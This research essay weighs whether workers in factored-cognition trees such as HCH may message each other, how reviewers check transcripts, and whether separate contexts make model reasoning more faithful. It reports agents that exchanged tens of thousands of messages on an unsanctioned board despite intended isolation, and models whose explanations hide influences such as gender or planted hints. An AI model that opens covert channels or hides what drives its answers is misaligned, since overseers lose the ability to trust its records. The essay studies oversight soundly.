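With pointers and messages, workers only add to a workspace. Ought also considers letting them overwrite it. A workspace could have named registers, each of which holds a question and its answer until a new result replaces them. Suppose the worker at the root of the multiplication tree keeps 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700 in register A and 50 × 5019 = 250,950 in register B. She asks for the sum of the two answers and puts the result in A, which now reads 1,505,700 + 250,950 = 1,756,650. The workspace stays short, but it no longer shows that 1,505,700 came from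 300 × 5019. A transcript that stores only the final workspace is therefore incomplete, even though no information has crossed between branches. A complete transcript has to keep every revision and record which one each worker saw.

Ought worries that one person making all the edits would remember the deleted text, whereas a series of workers would each see only the current revision. It suggests giving each person 15 minutes to make a single change. This also helps reviewers, who can compare the text before and after each change. Reviewers still have to check the finished workspace, because one worker may delete a condition that seems irrelevant, such as "in the evening", and a later worker may then rely on the figure it applied to.

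A system can go further and keep workspaces open after they return an answer. In an ordinary tree, one bad decision at the top can ruin the result, and nobody can go back to fix it. Ought would start each workspace with an empty answer and show it to a series of workers, who each make a small improvement or pass. When an answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, so someone has to look at it again. It does the same to the child's workspace when a parent rewrites a question. The system can handle new information from outside the same way. If a user corrects a bus speed, only the workspaces that depend on it need more work.

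In the 121-node tree, a changed answer in the bottom row can make the four workspaces above it stale, one after another, up to the root. If the root then rewrites its questions, the effects can spread back down to the other 120 nodes. A parent and child might even trigger updates in each other indefinitely, as each new answer prompts a new question and vice versa. Each worker sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which comes next. Ought thinks looping over all the workspaces may be good enough if the aim is to reach good answers eventually.

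The transcript has to store each version of each workspace, the reason for each stale mark, and the versions of the children's answers that each parent used. A local check applies only to the versions the reviewer read. If she approves the performance node on Monday and its answer about waiting times changes on Tuesday, she has to check it again.

But if work stops with no stale marks left, and changes have spread only between parents and children, the current questions and answers form an ordinary tree. A reviewer can check each answer against the current answers of its children and ignore the older versions, unless she wants to find out how a mistake got in. Lasting workspaces come after pointers to workers in Ought's taxonomy, yet they can leave a result easier to check than one that depends on a single lateral message.

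### Recorded but not readable

Even if a log makes every channel visible, defenders of the strict tree can object that a complete record may be too long or too entangled to read. Length is the weaker argument for banning side channels, because strict trees can also produce long records. For example, sorting a million elements by halving and merging can take nearly 19 million comparisons.

Ought's proposal for meta-execution would produce even longer records. It replaces a worker's decision with a tree of workers who decide what that worker should do. They see the original question only through pointers, which lead from the question to its words and from each word to its letters. This may let them analyse in small pieces a text that would make someone malfunction if she read it whole. If each of the 121 answers in the transit tree came from a tree of the same size, there would be 14,641 nodes,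 and some reviewers would be checking steps as small as whether a word starts with R.

A large enough team could in principle review all of such a transcript, because each check is short and independent of the others. Entanglement removes that independence. When answers rely on distant workers' histories, several reviewers have to read the same histories, and each has to understand parts of the problem that the division of labour was supposed to keep separate.

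Software can shorten a record, but this may hide mistakes. *CoLFA* (2026) presents a method for finding which agent and step caused a failure in a group of AI agents. The same content may appear in the records of the agent that produced it, the handoff, and the agent that used it, so the method replaces some of the repetition with references to the original text. This loses nothing, because a reader can follow the reference, just as a worker can open a pointer. The method also truncates very long texts, marking the gaps, and keeps only the beginning and end of long tool outputs. A mistake that shows only in the middle of such an output would still be in the full record, but not in the shortened version given to the model that looks for it.

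### Enforcing the rule

A strict tree has its advantages only if workers can't reach each other by another route. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Those agents were not an amplification tree, but a tree's designers would face the same problem if its workers could all write to a shared resource.

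An unrecorded message is especially harmful when side channels are banned, because the reviewer believes the workers exchanged only the questions and answers in front of her. If she expects side channels, she has a reason to ask whether the log contains every message. But workers who are allowed to send recorded messages can still send others in secret, so designers who allow recorded channels have to block unrecorded ones as thoroughly as designers who allow none. Investigators may also recover more messages than they can read. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of their analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

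## The case for lateral coordination, and what its absence costs

The arguments so far have mostly been about what a reviewer can read. The strongest doubts about strict trees are about whether people or models who can't talk to each other can solve a hard problem at all.

### Wentworth's argument from organisations

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argues that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, yet their organisations work badly, so he rejects the defence that HCH is different because everyone in it is only trying to help. He blames a shortage of good interfaces, meaning places to divide a problem so that people working on one part need to know little about the others. Businesses could earn a lot of money by finding such divisions, so he takes their failure as evidence that good ones are rare. He wrote the argument as a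 deliberately one-sided rant and says that his considered view is less harsh.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who knows what a deal is for writes the contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a contract expert to do better than the pair. A likely reason is that the owner can't tell which facts about the business matter legally, so he leaves out some that do, and the lawyer doesn't know to ask about them.

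An engineer who shares these doubts argues more directly for lateral messages. On this engineer's teams, ten people designing a complicated device had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task largely overlapped. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone saw what the user really needed. The engineer expects that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. In a strict tree, the worker on the laser might report that no available laser meets the specification. The parent would then have to guess that the worker on the algorithm could relax that specification.

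One of Wentworth's critics says that economic theories of why organisations waste effort nearly all assume that people want different things, and asks why HCH, whose workers share aims and have unlimited free labour, would have the same trouble. Wentworth replies that he has worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though nobody was competing for credit. He also thinks that prices are useful even among people with a common goal, because they show how much a choice burdens others. In support, another reader describes a shared house that had spent hours each week negotiating rules during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other's reports, but charging each person for the infection risk they took still removed most of the need to negotiate.

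Another critic notes that an AI system can use one model for every node. Designers could then work out an elaborate protocol once, whereas in a company every employee has to learn it. Wentworth accepts this point, but says that if the proposal depends on it, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority. He is less persuaded by the argument that a large enough bureaucracy might have strategies that no human organisation has. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, but in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

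### Inefficient or incapable

The most important reply for strict trees is that Wentworth has shown only that HCH would be inefficient. With unlimited labour, HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking. The root could give a hard question to many teams without dividing it, ask others to criticise their work, and ask still others to compare the results.

Wentworth thinks some failures would remain no matter how much labour was available. A person who can't tell real experts from prestigious fakes can't delegate that judgement, because she would then have to judge the person she delegated it to. And if the person at the root asks a question that doesn't convey what she wants, nobody below her knows enough to correct it. His critic answers that a carefully chosen team at each node would probably notice such dangers and plan for them. Wentworth objects that someone watching the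 system work couldn't tell whether the team had missed something unless they already knew what to look for.

Messages between siblings would not fix these two failures. A root who can't recognise expertise has the same problem when the experts talk to each other. A badly worded question needs a conversation between parent and child, which Ought's follow-up messages would allow. Lateral messages would help in the case the engineer complained about, where two workers each hold half of a solution and their parent doesn't know it.

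Wentworth's remedy also suggests that his objection is to the hierarchy. He thinks many copies of himself could do well if they lived in something like a society, with small teams working in person, forums where teams communicate with each other, and bounties on unsolved problems. This arrangement is closer to strong HCH than to a strict tree.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines workers who start knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working when the day ends. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating all of them. He chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design.

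Yudkowsky concedes that the workers could succeed by carrying out the steps of a program they don't understand. They would then be like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. As Yudkowsky points out, the man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. In the same way, well-meaning workers couldn't steer a computation towards good ends if none of them understood what it was doing. Yudkowsky's challenge is therefore to find an arrangement that is both capable and guided by its workers' intentions.

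Christiano agrees that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He says harmful behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures, and he hopes to keep these out as he makes the system more capable. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can break up cognitive work, and he wants to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

In the comments below the post, one reader finds it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could replace one scientist working for a year, but doubts that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could. A week leaves enough time to learn what others have found and add to it, but ten minutes doesn't. Another commenter, apparently Christiano, replies by asking what kind of knowledge couldn't be divided among workers. Each worker could be responsible for one constraint on a theory, without anyone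 holding the whole theory in mind. The commenter claims that anything people can formalise can be spread across many workers, and that intuition only gets people to the same conclusions faster.

Another reader asks about lateral links directly. In a program that searches through possible moves in a game, messages between parents and children are enough if the branches of the search are unrelated. But if the program could learn something in one branch that would improve its judgement in another, the branches need a link. The answer, again apparently from Christiano, is that a worker who needs something from another subtree can rerun that whole subtree as part of her own work. This is slower, but he doesn't intend the full tree to be fast. Training runs only a few nodes at a time, and the trained model replaces the rest.

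This defence works better for training than for review, because a full transcript requires someone to run every repeated subtree.

One participant in the discussion expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could break tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces. When another reader asked two years later, the participant reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including physics problems, but said it had been much slower than hoped.

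### Parts that don't fit together

The objections mix several problems, and lateral messages would reduce some of them more than others. One problem is that siblings can find out too late that their answers rest on different assumptions. Suppose that in the 121-node transit tree, the usefulness subtree's answer is based on a bus every 10 minutes and the costs subtree's answer on one every 15. Both answers may be right for the questions asked. Only the root sees both, and she can notice the conflict only if the answers mention the bus frequency. If she notices, she has to ask one of the questions again, which may mean redoing the work of 40 nodes. An early message between the two subtrees could have prevented this.

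If the root foresees the problem, she can avoid it without lateral messages. She asks one child to choose a frequency, waits for the answer, and copies it into the questions on usefulness and costs. This takes one more child and some waiting. So the conflicts that take a lot of extra work are those the parent didn't foresee, and these will be common if good interfaces are as rare as Wentworth thinks.

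Running the other subtree again may not help here, because a bus frequency is a choice. A new worker might reasonably choose 12 minutes, and the tree would then contain three frequencies. An AI model could reproduce the original choice if it ran deterministically on exactly the same question, but the costs worker doesn't know what that question was. Rerunning would help if the costs worker needed a fact instead, such as the length of line 4, because a careful new worker should find the same length.

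### What a short question leaves out

A worker's knowledge can also get lost when she has to put it into a few words. Wentworth argues that this happens as soon as someone writes the question down. A researcher who wants to understand knowledge may end up with a tidy definition of the word "knowledge" that doesn't fit the original purpose of the research. He says that in software companies, a manager can explain an entire problem to the staff without dividing it up, and they may still solve the wrong one.

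Lateral messages have the same weakness, since they are also short texts. They help only if the recipient knows better than the parent which details matter. For example, the worker on costs might ask the worker on speeds whether a figure was for rush hour, a question that might not occur to their parent. If the parent knows the missing detail, a follow-up question to the parent would be enough.

### Repeated work

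The remaining drawback, and the easiest to measure, is that without lateral messages, different branches of a tree may solve the same problem repeatedly. The Fibonacci numbers, defined by F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1 and F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2), give an extreme example. A worker asked for F(20) asks one child for F(19) and another for F(18). The child working on F(19) also needs F(18), but she doesn't know that a sibling is already finding it, so she asks a child of her own.

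Let C(n) be the number of nodes needed to find F(n) this way. F(0) and F(1) take one node each, and every larger case takes one node plus the nodes below it:

C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2) = 2F(n + 1) − 1.

Finding F(20) takes 2F(21) − 1 nodes, which is 21,891 because F(21) is 10,946. The tree contains only 21 distinct questions, F(0) to F(20), so workers answer many of them repeatedly, including F(10) 89 times and F(1) 6,765 times.

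| Arrangement | Nodes that do the work | Why |
|---|---:|---|
| Plain recursion | 21,891 | Every question gets a new worker |
| Stored answers | 21 | Each distinct question gets one worker |
| Paired questions | 20 | Each child returns two neighbouring numbers |

The last row is also a strict tree. The root asks a single child for both F(19) and F(18), that child asks its own child for F(18) and F(17), and so on down to F(1) and F(0). Each worker gets both numbers she needs in one answer. So a tree can avoid repeated work without lateral messages, but only if someone finds a way to divide the problem so that the workers' needs don't overlap. This is easy for Fibonacci numbers, but for a research question it may be as hard as doing the research.

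Written proofs have the same difficulty. A mathematician normally proves a lemma once and cites it wherever she needs it. In a strictly tree-shaped proof, she would have to prove it again at each use. Suppose a theorem rests on two lemmas, each of these rests on the same two simpler lemmas, and so on for 20 levels. The proof has 41 statements with citations, but 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, if every use needs its own copy. A reviewer of the longer proof would mostly reread the same lemmas, though someone might find a different tree-shaped proof with less repetition.

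### When workers can safely reuse answers

A system can avoid repeating work by storing each finished answer and returning it whenever a worker asks the same question. Stored answers are technically a side channel, but a worker who receives one sees what she would have seen if a new child had given the same answer, so her local check stays the same.

Reusing a stored answer works only if the question means the same thing wherever it occurs and the answer depends only on the question and on reference material that doesn't change. The system must never edit a stored answer, and the transcript must link each use to the node that produced it. Reviewers can then check the 21 Fibonacci nodes in the order they finished, checking F(10) once instead of 89 times. The composition proof still holds because each answer relies only on answers that already existed.

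Questions that rely on unstated context break these conditions. A system that matches only the words would confuse the evening and rush-hour answers to "How long is a round trip on line 4?" Questions that contain a pointer to a worker have the same problem if the worker's history has changed since someone last asked.

Reuse also increases the effect of each mistake. If one of the 89 workers on F(10) in the plain tree answers 56 instead of 55, the root returns 6,766, which is 1 too high. If a system with stored answers makes the same mistake, it uses the wrong number everywhere and returns 6,854, which is 89 too high. However, the stored version has only one answer for F(10) to check and correct.

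Some systems reuse a person's actions as well as their answers. Ought built a program called Affable that records what people do as they answer questions and can turn the record into readable code. Its developer, Derek Elkins, tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After people had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate every other expression automatically. Elkins checked what it had learned by reading the code. A reviewer could do the same, checking a rule once instead of reading thousands of steps that follow it. But the lambda calculus has exact rules, and a worker who judges whether a bus service is reliable may not follow any rule that a program could extract from two examples.

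### People working ten minutes at a time

Ought tested how well people could solve problems in small pieces, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and programming. In its relay experiments, one person worked on a puzzle for 10 minutes and left, then the next person continued from there. Participants shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The organisers didn't tell them how to divide the work, because they wanted to see what strategies people would invent.

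98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four in about 47 hours of work. Only 25 of the 40 puzzles received at least five attempts, so many of the failures may have come from a lack of time. Ought also found that some participants couldn't have solved such puzzles even on their own, and that people needed several attempts to learn to make the next person's work easier instead of trying to get as far as possible. The experiments had no comparison group of people working alone on the same puzzles, so they don't give a reliable figure for the slowdown.

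The notes often became a burden. One participant sometimes needed the full 10 minutes to read the puzzle and a long document about earlier attempts. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, 41 people took turns, and a mistake in one line of code survived to the end. Wentworth repeats another participant's account that a puzzle usually got solved when one person ignored the notes and did all of it in a single turn.

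Wentworth treats these results as strong evidence against dividing up hard problems. They are some evidence that 10 minutes is too short for strangers who haven't practised. But a relay is a chain rather than a tree, and its participants could all read and change the same notes and discuss strategy in a chat. The experiments therefore tested limited time and context, and they can't show what happens when siblings aren't allowed to talk.

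Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, a program for dividing questions into trees. Each session had 7 to 10 participants, who worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours, or about 6 to 24 times as long. Ought thought the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

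Time pressure explains part of the difficulty. Ought concluded that a limit of 90 seconds made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much they could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters each way. The Mosaic participants also discussed strategy and problems in a chat, so even these trees weren't strict. Every session used a tree, so there was no other structure to compare it with. Some of the slowdown comes from dividing the work at all, and lateral messages would not remove that part.

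### AI agents with and without peer links

Experiments with AI agents allow a closer comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget for every design. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may coordinate better or have less need to coordinate.

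In the centralized design, an orchestrator gives tasks to agents that can't message each other, then combines their results. This resembles a strict tree with one level below the root, although the orchestrator can return to the same agents over several rounds, and all of them act in a shared environment. The hybrid design keeps the orchestrator and adds a limited number of messages between the agents. Of the study's comparisons, the one between these two designs comes closest to measuring what lateral messages add.

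| Task set | Single agent | Centralized | Hybrid | Change from adding peer links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% | −2.7 points |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% | +6.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% | +0.5 points |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 0 points |

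The Workbench figure for the hybrid design is doubtful. The figure in the table is based on Kim and colleagues' statement that the design scored 1.2% below the single agent, but they also report a success rate of 0.21. The software result is imprecise because each combination covered only 20 problems and typically had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Finance Agent suits a tree well. One agent can read news about regulation, another can read company filings, and a third can look at operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. Peer links didn't help because the agents had little to settle among themselves. PlanCraft is different because each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralized system gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting,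 although only the crafting agent was needed. Peer links recovered some of the lost performance, as the case for lateral coordination would predict. But the single agent did far better than either group, so it was best not to divide the task.

Peer links also used resources. The hybrid design averaged 44.3 turns, compared with 27.7 for the centralized one, and because the budgets were matched, the extra messages left less room for other work. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid design and 1.8% in the centralized one. Overall, the centralized design succeeded 46.3% of the time and the hybrid 45.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

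The study's results for context are in some tension with the idea that passing everything through a parent loses information. The rate of failures to use something already established was 8.3% with an orchestrator and no peer links, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent, even though a single agent has its whole history available. An orchestrator combining several reports may be more likely to notice what is missing from them.

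A fully decentralized design, in which every agent could message every other, beat the centralized one on Workbench (66.4%), PlanCraft (33.2%) and web research (34.7% against about 31.9%). It did worse on financial analysis and software repairs. This comparison is harder to interpret because the decentralized design both removes the orchestrator and adds messages.

### The error factors of 17.2 and 4.4

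Kim and colleagues also report two often-quoted error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones, and the difference reflects the effect of having someone check and combine the work. The independent agents don't exchange any messages, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them, so the difference doesn't show that a central coordinator prevents errors from spreading. The effect of adding lateral messages to a system that already has an orchestrator is the difference between 4.4 for the centralized design and 5.1 for the hybrid.

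These factors also don't count wrong answers. They estimate, from the text the agents produce while working, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The study has a separate measure for wrong answers, which divides the failure rate of a group by that of a single agent:

task-level factor = (1 − group's success rate) ÷ (1 − single agent's success rate).

Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Applying the formula to the overall success rates gives 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for centralized ones and 1.03 for the hybrid. So independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The factor varies widely between tasks. For the centralized design, it is 0.57 on financial analysis, where the group failed much less often than a single agent, and 1.66 on PlanCraft. In the study's statistical model, which controls for the other measures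 of coordination, the larger error factors had no significant effect on performance.

### Measuring the cost directly

None of these experiments compares a strict tree with the same tree plus lateral messages. To do so, researchers could give the same model the same problems under several conditions, with an equal total budget for reading and writing. In the first condition, information would pass only between parents and children. In the second, workers could also reuse stored answers, which would show how much of the strict tree's disadvantage comes from repeated work. In the third, siblings could send each other short recorded messages. In the fourth, the same messages would go to the parent, who would decide whether to pass them on. If the third condition did better than the fourth, the direct route would matter, not just the additional information. Giving the whole budget to a single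 worker would show whether dividing the problem was worthwhile.

The problems should vary in how much their parts depend on each other. Researchers could write sets of transit problems in which the subtrees share no decisions, one decision or five, and vary whether the root's question mentions the shared decisions. If lateral messages help mainly by keeping the parts compatible, their advantage should grow with the number of shared decisions and shrink when the root's question mentions them.

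If about half the answers are right, and each of two conditions gets separate problems, the experiment would need roughly 1,570 problems per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 10 points would need about 390 per condition. Giving every condition the same problems would probably reduce these numbers.

Researchers should also plant mistakes in some transcripts and give them to reviewers with a fixed amount of time. They would then know, for each condition, how often the system was right and how often reviewers caught its mistakes. If lateral messages raised accuracy by 6 points but led reviewers to miss twice as many planted mistakes, designers could decide whether that was a good trade for their task.

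## Whether separate contexts make the written steps more faithful

The case for a strict tree depends on the written steps being faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answers. Faithfulness matters less when the reviewer can derive the answer herself, as in the multiplication example. But when a worker judges that a bus line is reliable enough, her reasons make the judgment plausible without proving it. If she reached it some other way, a reviewer who approves those reasons learns nothing about the judgment.

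### Hidden influences and ignored steps

A model's answer can depend on something its explanation doesn't mention. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gave gender as a reason. Each explanation looks sensible on its own, so a reader would have to compare results across the swap to see gender's influence.

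A model can also give the same answer regardless of its written steps. Reading the steps won't reveal this either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a fully consistent chain of reasoning may be an explanation the model made up afterwards. To find out, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

Separate contexts should help most with hidden influences. If a question about two transit designs mentions that the mayor prefers trams, that can't sway the worker assigned to waiting times unless her parent passes it on. The root worker, however, sees that preference both when she chooses the subquestions and when she weighs the answers.

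### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

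The experiment compared three ways of reasoning before answering:

- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in free text.
- In single-context decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another, with the original question and all its earlier text in view.
- In separate-context decomposition, it writes the subquestions, but a fresh copy of the model answers each one without seeing the original question.

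The separate-context method is a strict tree with one level below the root. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the all-time scoring record. The parent writes three subquestions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet. A child names the player as LeBron James, and the parent rewrites the next subquestion as "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" Once the parent has the answers it needs, the model gets a final prompt with the original question, the subquestions and the subanswers, and chooses an option.

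Radhakrishnan and colleagues used two tests to check whether the model ignored its written steps. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off at different points and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. The test's score is higher when the model needed more of its reasoning to reach that answer. In the other test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerate the steps after it, and answer again.

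They also used two tests for hidden influences. One added a remark that the user thought a particular wrong option was correct. The other arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, then asked questions whose right answer wasn't A. The researchers checked that the written reasoning didn't mention these features, so a fall in accuracy suggested a hidden influence.

| Average over the four question sets | Chain of thought | Single context | Separate contexts |
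|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under a biasing context | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Separate contexts did best on all three measures of faithfulness and worst on accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, and separate contexts improved on that score only about a third as much as chain of thought did.

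### The format and the separation

Single-context decomposition has the question-and-answer format of a tree without the isolation, so it can be used to estimate how much each contributes. Most of the gain on inserted errors came from the format, which raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 points, while separating the contexts added another 4.9. With truncation, separation contributed more, adding 8.8 points compared with 0.9 from the format.

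Without separate contexts, the format made the model more sensitive to bias. The averages in the table combine two tests, and the methods differed clearly only in the one with the user's suggestion. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with a single context and 9.2 with separate contexts. When the right answer in the examples was always A, accuracy changed by only −1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points, respectively. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the 2.1-point gain is noise.

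The suggestion also reversed the ranking on accuracy. Subtracting the falls from the averages in the table gives about 73% for separate contexts, 65% for chain of thought and 57% for a single context. Separate contexts lowered accuracy by a few points when the question had no misleading remark, but raised it by more when it had one.

However, the final prompt in the separate-context method also told the model that the subanswers had been chosen for their accuracy and that it should defer to them. The single-context prompt had no such instruction. Some of the extra sensitivity to truncation and inserted errors may therefore come from the instruction, which may also have helped the model resist the user's suggestion. Repeating the experiment with the same instruction in both conditions could separate its effect from that of isolation.

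In a follow-up test, users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how often the model's answer disagreed with the user. A model unaffected by these views would disagree about half the time. The rate was 14.7% with separate contexts, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought and 5.2% for a single context. But the researchers don't consider this a gain in faithfulness, because the model had reasoned openly about what the user believed and so hadn't hidden the influence. They think separate contexts probably reduced the influence because the parent failed to put the user's views into the subquestions. Leaving out information in this way would make answers worse when the question depends on it.

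### What the measures leave open

All these measures are proxies, since nobody could observe the model's reasoning directly. They also describe the written steps as a whole. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that such tests don't show how much a model relies on each step. A root could score well while depending heavily on the answer about costs and hardly at all on the one about risks.

Even with separate contexts, which scored best, the model may often ignore its written steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for separate contexts, where 33.6% of answers changed, then in at least a third of the corrupted samples the model kept an answer that its steps no longer supported.

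This can happen at the final step, for example. In one published sample, the question is when to watch out for vampires. The subanswers were that vampires don't exist in folklore, that they are active at night, that the phase of the moon affects them, and that the time to watch out is during a new moon. The options included "at night" and one saying that vampires aren't real, but the model chose "in dark places", which none of the subanswers mentions. A reviewer could notice this gap, but if the model had ignored the subanswers and happened to choose an option they supported, the transcript would look fine.

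The trees were also shallow and the questions fairly easy. The model got about four in five right with no written reasoning, so it often had little need of the subanswers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that altering a reasoning step leads to a wrong answer much more often on harder tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the hardest arithmetic they tried, numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

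Harder questions might therefore make a root's answer depend more on its children's answers than the 2023 results suggest. But decomposition also makes each subquestion easier, and on easy questions the model's answers mostly didn't depend on its written working. So splitting a problem finely could make the answers passed between nodes more important while making the reasoning inside each node less informative. Jia and Mu didn't test trees, and their three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inserted errors had less effect on the model trained to reason at length.

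Relying on subanswers can also lead to wrong answers. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent answers questions about a long text by querying subagents that each read one chunk. Asked for the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia, one subagent found a passage about a Russian grand duchess called Elena and returned her husband's name. Another subagent returned evidence against this answer, but the lead agent, which couldn't see the passage behind either reply, accepted it. The record was faithful on this point, since the wrong answer did come from a recorded subanswer.

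### A partial repeat on newer models

Separate contexts have since become common practice. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives each subagent its own context window, mainly to keep unneeded material out of the main conversation. But no one appears to have fully repeated the 2023 experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest evidence is a comparison by Luo and colleagues, who rebuilt the separate-context method for three small models released in 2026. They used 100 items from a test of social bias. Each item pairs a description of two people who differ in, say, age or religion with a question that the description doesn't answer. The researchers measured how much changing each fact in a description affected the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations cited that fact as an influence. The score is the correlation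 between these two measures, so a score of 1 would mean that the explanations most often cite the facts with the most influence.

Luo and colleagues also tested their own method, which they call removal. A second model deletes every fact that the first explanation didn't credit, and the original model answers the shortened question in a new context.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Separate contexts | Removal | Both |
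|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Separate contexts improved the score for every model, but by at most 0.095, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. On another measure, based on whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer to a changed question, the two Qwen models did slightly better with separate contexts and Gemma did worse.

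The results for hidden influences are more discouraging. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers counted 12 facts that influenced the ordinary answers much more than the explanations implied. Removal cut this number to 6, but separate contexts didn't reduce it, even though the researchers instructed the parent to leave unnecessary background out of the subquestions. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the parent still seeing the whole description when it decides what to ask.

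This suggests that a tree's designers should also control what information the root receives. They could remove the mayor's preference before anyone divides the question, provided they know in advance that it is irrelevant. Removal instead relies on the model's own explanation to identify what is irrelevant, which works only if the model cites the same facts as reasons each time. Qwen3.5-9B was inconsistent, and its number of hidden influences didn't fall.

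Hidden influences remain common in these newer models. In a separate test with planted hints, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B 0.120 on a scale where 1 means the model always acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. Evidence on how training affects faithfulness is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models. *RFEval* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can reduce faithfulness. The 2023 figures therefore may not hold for current models.

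### Reasoning inside a node

A strict tree restricts what passes between nodes, but not the reasoning inside each node. This was true even in the 2023 experiment, whose instructions allowed a child node to work through a subquestion step by step before marking a short result to return. Current models may write thousands of words before they answer. Designers can add this text to the transcript, but separate contexts don't make it faithful.

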